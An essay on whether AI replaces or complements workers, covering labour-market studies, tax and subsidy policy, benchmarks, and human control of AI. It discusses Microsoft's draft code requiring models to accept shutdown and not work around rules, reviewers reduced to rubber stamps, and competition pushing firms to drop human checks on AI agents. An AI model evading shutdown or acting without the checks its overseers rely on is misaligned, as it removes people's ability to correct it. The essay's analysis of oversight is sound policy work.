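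The first step is the weakest, because a machine doesn't have to resemble a person to replace one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, give the example of the automatic telephone switch, which did not think or talk like an operator but nearly eliminated a job that had once employed over 200,000 Americans. Conversely, a language model that writes like a person may help a shopkeeper with poor English deal with foreign suppliers. Wages depend on whether the machine competes with workers, however it does the work.

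Whether making workers more productive creates more jobs for them depends on demand. If jet engines let each pilot fly passengers four times as far in an hour, airlines need more pilots only if people fly more than four times as much. Air travel did grow by more than that, and so did the number of pilots grow. Brynjolfsson points out that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he takes as a sign that most technology has made workers more valuable, but he warns that newer technology may be different.

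Retired people are a partial counterexample to the third step. They do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions, partly because they vote. But they also contributed for decades, and their working relatives might otherwise have to support them. A whole population without work might therefore find its income harder to defend.

For the fourth step, Brynjolfsson gives a different reason for each group. Researchers like to copy a human skill because the human proves that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the saving than to redesign the business. Governments tax work more heavily than investment. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

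He also argues that replacement creates less wealth than collaboration. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time, they would have had leisure and free pottery, but their medicine would still have included bloodletting. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument for doing new things instead of doing old things more cheaply, but it doesn't show that people have to do the new things themselves.

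### AI that complements workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, propose steering AI towards tools that make people's skills more valuable. They illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. One tool guides an uncertified worker through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, recommends tests and generates practice cases.

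Both tools could achieve human augmentation, but the first makes the mechanics' training worthless. A human-machine combination can therefore outperform the human alone and still be bad for the people who used to do the job, so the experiments on accuracy cannot settle whether collaboration is good for workers.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the only technology certain to help workers is the kind that creates new tasks for them. Computer networks and automatic heating and lighting, for example, gave electricians complicated systems to plan and maintain. Even then, a new task creates work for people only if a machine can't do it as well for less, and this condition matters more each year.

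They expect AI to be better at collaborating than at working alone in most expert jobs. They argue that an automatic system must be almost flawless, whereas a doctor benefits from a stethoscope that is far from perfect. But unlike a stethoscope, AI can suggest a wrong diagnosis that the doctor then accepts. Imperfect advice made some of the radiologists' readings worse. The argument also weakens as machines fail less often.

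Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may pass over these tools, even if they are useful, because a firm can profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose ten skilled workers bring in $1.6 million a year. The firm pays each of them $100,000, although they could earn only $70,000 elsewhere, and keeps $600,000. Machines costing $700,000 a year would bring in only $1.4 million, but the firm would still switch because its profit would rise to $700,000. The workers would lose $300,000 between them, three times what the firm gained.

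Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. Their customers want to cut costs, their existing business is built around software that does so, and many developers see full machine intelligence as the highest goal of their field. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that their assessment of what firms are buying is informal, so the size of the bias towards automation is unknown.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, argues that the category of "pro-worker AI" is confused. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, he points out, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities can lower the expert's pay. Education has the same effect, yet people don't consider universal literacy bad for workers. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will help workers, and that most of the proposed policies have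 no clear connection to a market failure.

The contradiction is less serious than Gans suggests, because expertise can become both more common and better paid if demand for it grows faster than supply. His point about prediction is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an AI teaching aid and say that schools using it "might ultimately want to hire more teachers", but a school with a tight budget might use it to teach larger classes.

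### When automation opens a job to more people

*The Turing Transformation* replies more directly to Brynjolfsson. It argues that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation", because automating a task that only a few people can do may open the job to many others. The argument rests on a small model.

Suppose a product needs one skilled task and one ordinary task. Of 300 workers, 100 have the skill, and each can make one product a day, worth £100. The other 200 are so slow at the skilled task that no firm in the trade hires them, and they earn £40 a day elsewhere. Then an AI takes over the skilled task for £40 a product. Every worker can now spend the whole day on the ordinary task, which would be enough for two products, but splitting the job between person and machine wastes 40 per cent of that output. Each worker therefore makes 1.2 products a day, worth £120. The AI costs £48 of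 that, which leaves £72.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People working in the trade | 100 | 300 |
| Most that a skilled worker can earn in a day | £100 | £72 |
| Most that each of the others can earn in a day | £40 | £72 |
| Most that all 300 can earn in a day | £18,000 | £21,600 |

The skilled workers may lose, but the other 200 gain more, so total pay rises and inequality falls. If all the workers had been skilled, nobody would have gained, and the threat of AI alone could have forced wages down, which is the trap Brynjolfsson describes.

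The result depends on firms competing for workers. If thousands more people could do the ordinary task, firms would need to pay only slightly more than £40, and the firms or their customers would get the rest of the gain. It also depends on the AI being unable to do the ordinary task.

Taxis show how a tool that supplies expertise can open a job to more people, and how further automation can then remove that job. London's drivers typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and satellite navigation now gives anyone with a phone the same ability. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but by 2023 more than ten times as many Americans drove for Uber as had worked as professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. Many Uber drivers work part-time, so the number of drivers overstates the increase in work. Driverless taxis now automate the driving too, which leaves no job for the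 newcomers.

Call centres provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the output of about 5,000 customer-support agents as a software company introduced an AI that suggested replies. With the AI, agents resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced resolved about a third more, while the best hardly improved. The AI had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it spread their knowledge to everyone else. This helps newcomers but also makes the best agents easier to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to have legal rights over expertise that firms use in this way.

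*Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) concludes that automating tasks and augmenting labour are not opposites. The same tool may do both, which undermines any simple instruction that developers should build tools to help people instead of replacing them. This conclusion does not refute Brynjolfsson's worry about machines that can do every task in a job.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

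Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019. The figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

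Employers have mostly hired fewer of these workers rather than laid them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The shortfall estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued. The difference between industries more strongly suggests that AI played a role, but the industries that adopted AI early may also be the ones that overhired in 2021.

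Even if AI is responsible, the figures don't distinguish replacement from collaboration. A law firm may stop hiring juniors because an AI does their work alone, or because a senior lawyer can now do it with an AI's help. In the second case, the jobs disappear because of successful collaboration. Not hiring juniors may also make later collaboration harder, since they don't become the experts who could correct the AI.

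*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, comes closer to separating the two, using payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. As Brynjolfsson's theory predicts, the losses were concentrated where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mainly used it as an aid. But nobody assigned the two kinds of use at random, and jobs that are easy to automate may differ in other ways from jobs in which AI is an aid.

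AI may hurt workers' pay even where they keep their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in occupations with high AI use fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, and by 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. They found no effect on employment. Their explanation, that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, fits Brynjolfsson's second step. However, pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

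The finding of no effect on employment doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two studies. A fall in hiring among the youngest workers may not show up in the total for an occupation, and Edlich and Slok's data end a year before the Burning Glass report.

Forecasters are more optimistic about the number of jobs than about who will get them. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growth could be in the best-paid two-fifths.

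### Keeping a person in control

Human control would be a reason to keep people involved even if replacing them made everyone richer. A person who makes the final decision can stop a mistake before it does harm. That person can also hear appeals from the people affected and answer for the result.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) makes human control the main theme of its rules for Microsoft's own models. The 37-page draft should guide the models the company develops from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). The education magazine THE Journal reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy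 and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

A machine can be under this kind of control and still replace people. An agent could process a company's invoices for a year without anyone looking at them, and it would still obey the code if it stopped when told to. The code protects people's authority over the machine, whereas collaboration also gives them a part in the work. The two are connected because people need some understanding of the work to know when to stop the machine. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, so nobody knows how well a model would follow it.

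A person who formally makes every decision may have no more control than one who can only stop the machine. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Laws in many states required a doctor's review, and a doctor had formally made every decision. Cigna said the system sped up the payment of routine claims.

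Besides time, reviewers need the skill to recognise an error, information other than the machine's answer, and the freedom to reject that answer without being punished for slowing things down. If any of these is missing, the reviewer may serve only to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb responsibility for the failure of a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

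The writer Cory Doctorow calls a related arrangement a "reverse centaur". The person does whatever the machine can't yet do, at the machine's pace, instead of directing it. One of his examples is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that track the driver's eyes and report any lapse. The mechanic's tool for "any kid with a screwdriver" would create another reverse centaur. Licklider noticed this arrangement in 1960, in automated systems whose operators were there mainly to help the machine.

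A job can shift from collaboration to replacement without any change in the software. Suppose ten radiologists read 600 scans in an eight-hour day, with an AI providing a second opinion. Each scan gets eight minutes of a radiologist's time. If the hospital dismisses nine of them and has the tenth approve the AI's reports, each scan gets 48 seconds. A human is still in the loop but no longer has time to disagree with the AI.

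Defenders of replacement can also argue that accountability doesn't require a human reviewer. A court can make a company pay for the harm its machine causes, just as it can make a manufacturer pay for a faulty brake, and that gives the company a reason to prevent errors by whatever means work best. This is a good reply where money can repair the damage, but it is less satisfactory for decisions such as sending someone to prison or removing a child from its parents, where people may reasonably want the decision-maker to be someone who can listen to them.

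### Why tools turn into agents

Whatever its merits, collaboration may not be a stable choice. A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves the action to them, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some researchers had proposed building only tools because they seemed safer, but Gwern argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would displace tools for two reasons.

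The economic reason to let an AI act is that a person who has to read and carry out every suggestion is slow and expensive. A business that does so saves time and money, so its competitors must follow or lose customers. The technical reason is that acting also makes an AI better at finding answers. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which document to open or which line of reasoning deserves more computation, while a tool works with the data it receives. Someone who wants only a good answer may therefore prefer an agent.

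Events in 2026 fit the prediction. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* describes Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions, and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. In October, CNA reported a statement by Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half.

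These figures are counts of accounts, so they don't show what people let their agents do. Someone who asks an agent to compare flights but buys the ticket themselves is still using it as a tool. Anthropic's data on its programming agent are more informative. They show that experienced users approved steps one by one less often than new users did but kept supervising the agent.

Gwern's argument also matters less for personal agents, since many of the chores they take over were never anyone's job. A person whose agent cancels a subscription loses nothing by not taking part. The argument matters more where a business uses an agent in place of paid staff, or where nobody notices the agent's mistakes until they have done harm.

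Competition can lead firms to drop human checks even if every firm would prefer to keep them. Suppose two firms each choose whether to have a person check their AI's work, and their yearly profits in millions are as follows.

| | Firm B keeps the check | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the check | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| Firm A drops it | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

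Each firm earns more by dropping the check, whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 7 instead of 10. Neither can choose collaboration alone, but a law can help both choose it. A fine of 5 for dropping the check would make keeping it the better choice whatever the other firm did. If the check had merely wasted money, both firms would have earned more without it, and the law would have made everyone worse off. Gwern's argument therefore shows that individual firms can't easily hold out against agents, but it doesn't show that governments can't.

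Utah's prescribing pilots are an example of a government controlling how quickly AI takes over work from people. The AI can't prescribe without the state's permission, and physicians withdraw in stages. The state has this control because prescribing already required a licence, whereas a marketing firm doesn't need one to let an agent write its advertisements.

### Better benchmarks

Changing what developers compete on may be the easiest way to change their incentives. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents on real-world work, describes this as a shift away from testing the agent alone. Such tests could measure how much a system helps people and how well they understand it.

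It is difficult to choose which score a benchmark for collaboration should use. Suppose people working alone score 65. Model A scores 60 alone and 75 with a person, while model B scores 85 alone and 86 with a person. If the benchmark ranks models by the combined score, B wins, although people add almost nothing to it. If it ranks them by the gain over the better partner, A wins by 10 points to 1, although anyone who needs the work done well should choose B. A developer could also increase that gain by making a model worse at working alone. A useful benchmark would have to report the scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, and let buyers decide which matters.

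Centaur evaluations also cost more than ordinary benchmarks. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a test needs about 63 people per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models. A developer can run an automatic benchmark overnight and repeat it after every change. Benchmarks have steered AI research before, as when researchers competed to build image classifiers that surpassed human accuracy. A popular centaur benchmark might do the same, but there is no evidence yet that one has.

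### Taxes and public money

Brynjolfsson wants governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, as do Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose a worker needs $60,000 after tax to take a job, and software that does the same work costs $70,000 before tax. If taxes make up 30 per cent of the cost of employing the worker but only 10 per cent of the cost of the software, the worker costs about $86,000 and the software about $78,000, so the employer buys the software. If taxes make up 20 per cent of both, the worker costs $75,000 and the software $87,500, so the employer hires the worker.

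But equal taxes change an employer's choice only when the worker and the software cost nearly the same. If the software cost $5,000, no plausible reform would save the job. The main evidence for the policy comes from a 2020 model by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that ideal taxes on labour and capital would raise US employment by about 4 per cent. They based the model on the economy of the 2010s, before software could do much office work.

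There is better evidence that public money can influence which technology people adopt. A US law of 2009 paid hospitals to use electronic health records and later penalised those that didn't. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found that adoption then rose by about 14 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals, up from 3 before the law, but by only about 3 points a year among ineligible ones. Since government insurance pays for 43 per cent of US health spending, similar payments could favour AI that supports nurses and doctors. An inspector could easily verify that a hospital used electronic records, but it is much harder to verify that an AI complements a nurse's skill.

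Research funding has changed the direction of computing at least once. In 1962 Licklider joined the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, and used its budget to fund interactive computing, including Engelbart's laboratory. Much of the equipment he had listed two years earlier came out of that work. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues want some of this money spent on finding out which designs help people make better decisions. But hardly any company was trying to build what ARPA funded, whereas companies now employ most new AI researchers and can outspend the government.

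Sceptics doubt that any of these policies could be precise enough. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no policymaker can plan. This is a stronger objection to subsidising particular tools than to equalising taxes, because equal taxes leave the decisions to businesses. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives for the same reason.

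Other proposals try to protect workers without steering AI. The economist Gene Sperling, whose essay Irwin and Brown describe, wants to use some of the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million for training and other programmes and is exploring changes to corporate taxes. Its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its programmes began too recently to show results.

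### Legal duties of human review

The most direct policy is to require human involvement in decisions. Since 2018, European data-protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias.

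Such laws can keep a person in the process, but that person may do little checking, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds show. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its staff can oversee an algorithm effectively before using it.

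Duties of review also conflict with another popular proposal, relaxing licensing rules. Acemoglu and colleagues want to let nurses with good tools do some of a doctor's work, and City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* welcomes this part of their plan. But the rule that keeps a nurse from prescribing may also keep an AI from prescribing without a doctor. A state that wants to help nurses without speeding up replacement would have to loosen the rule only for people.

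Regulators could test whether a reviewer has real control by planting errors. Airports already use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices. An insurer could likewise mix 100 wrongly rejected claims into its doctors' work. If the doctors caught only 10, the regulator would know that the review was a formality, and could demand more time per claim or fewer claims per doctor. Planted errors would have to resemble the machine's real ones, though, and the test couldn't cover kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.
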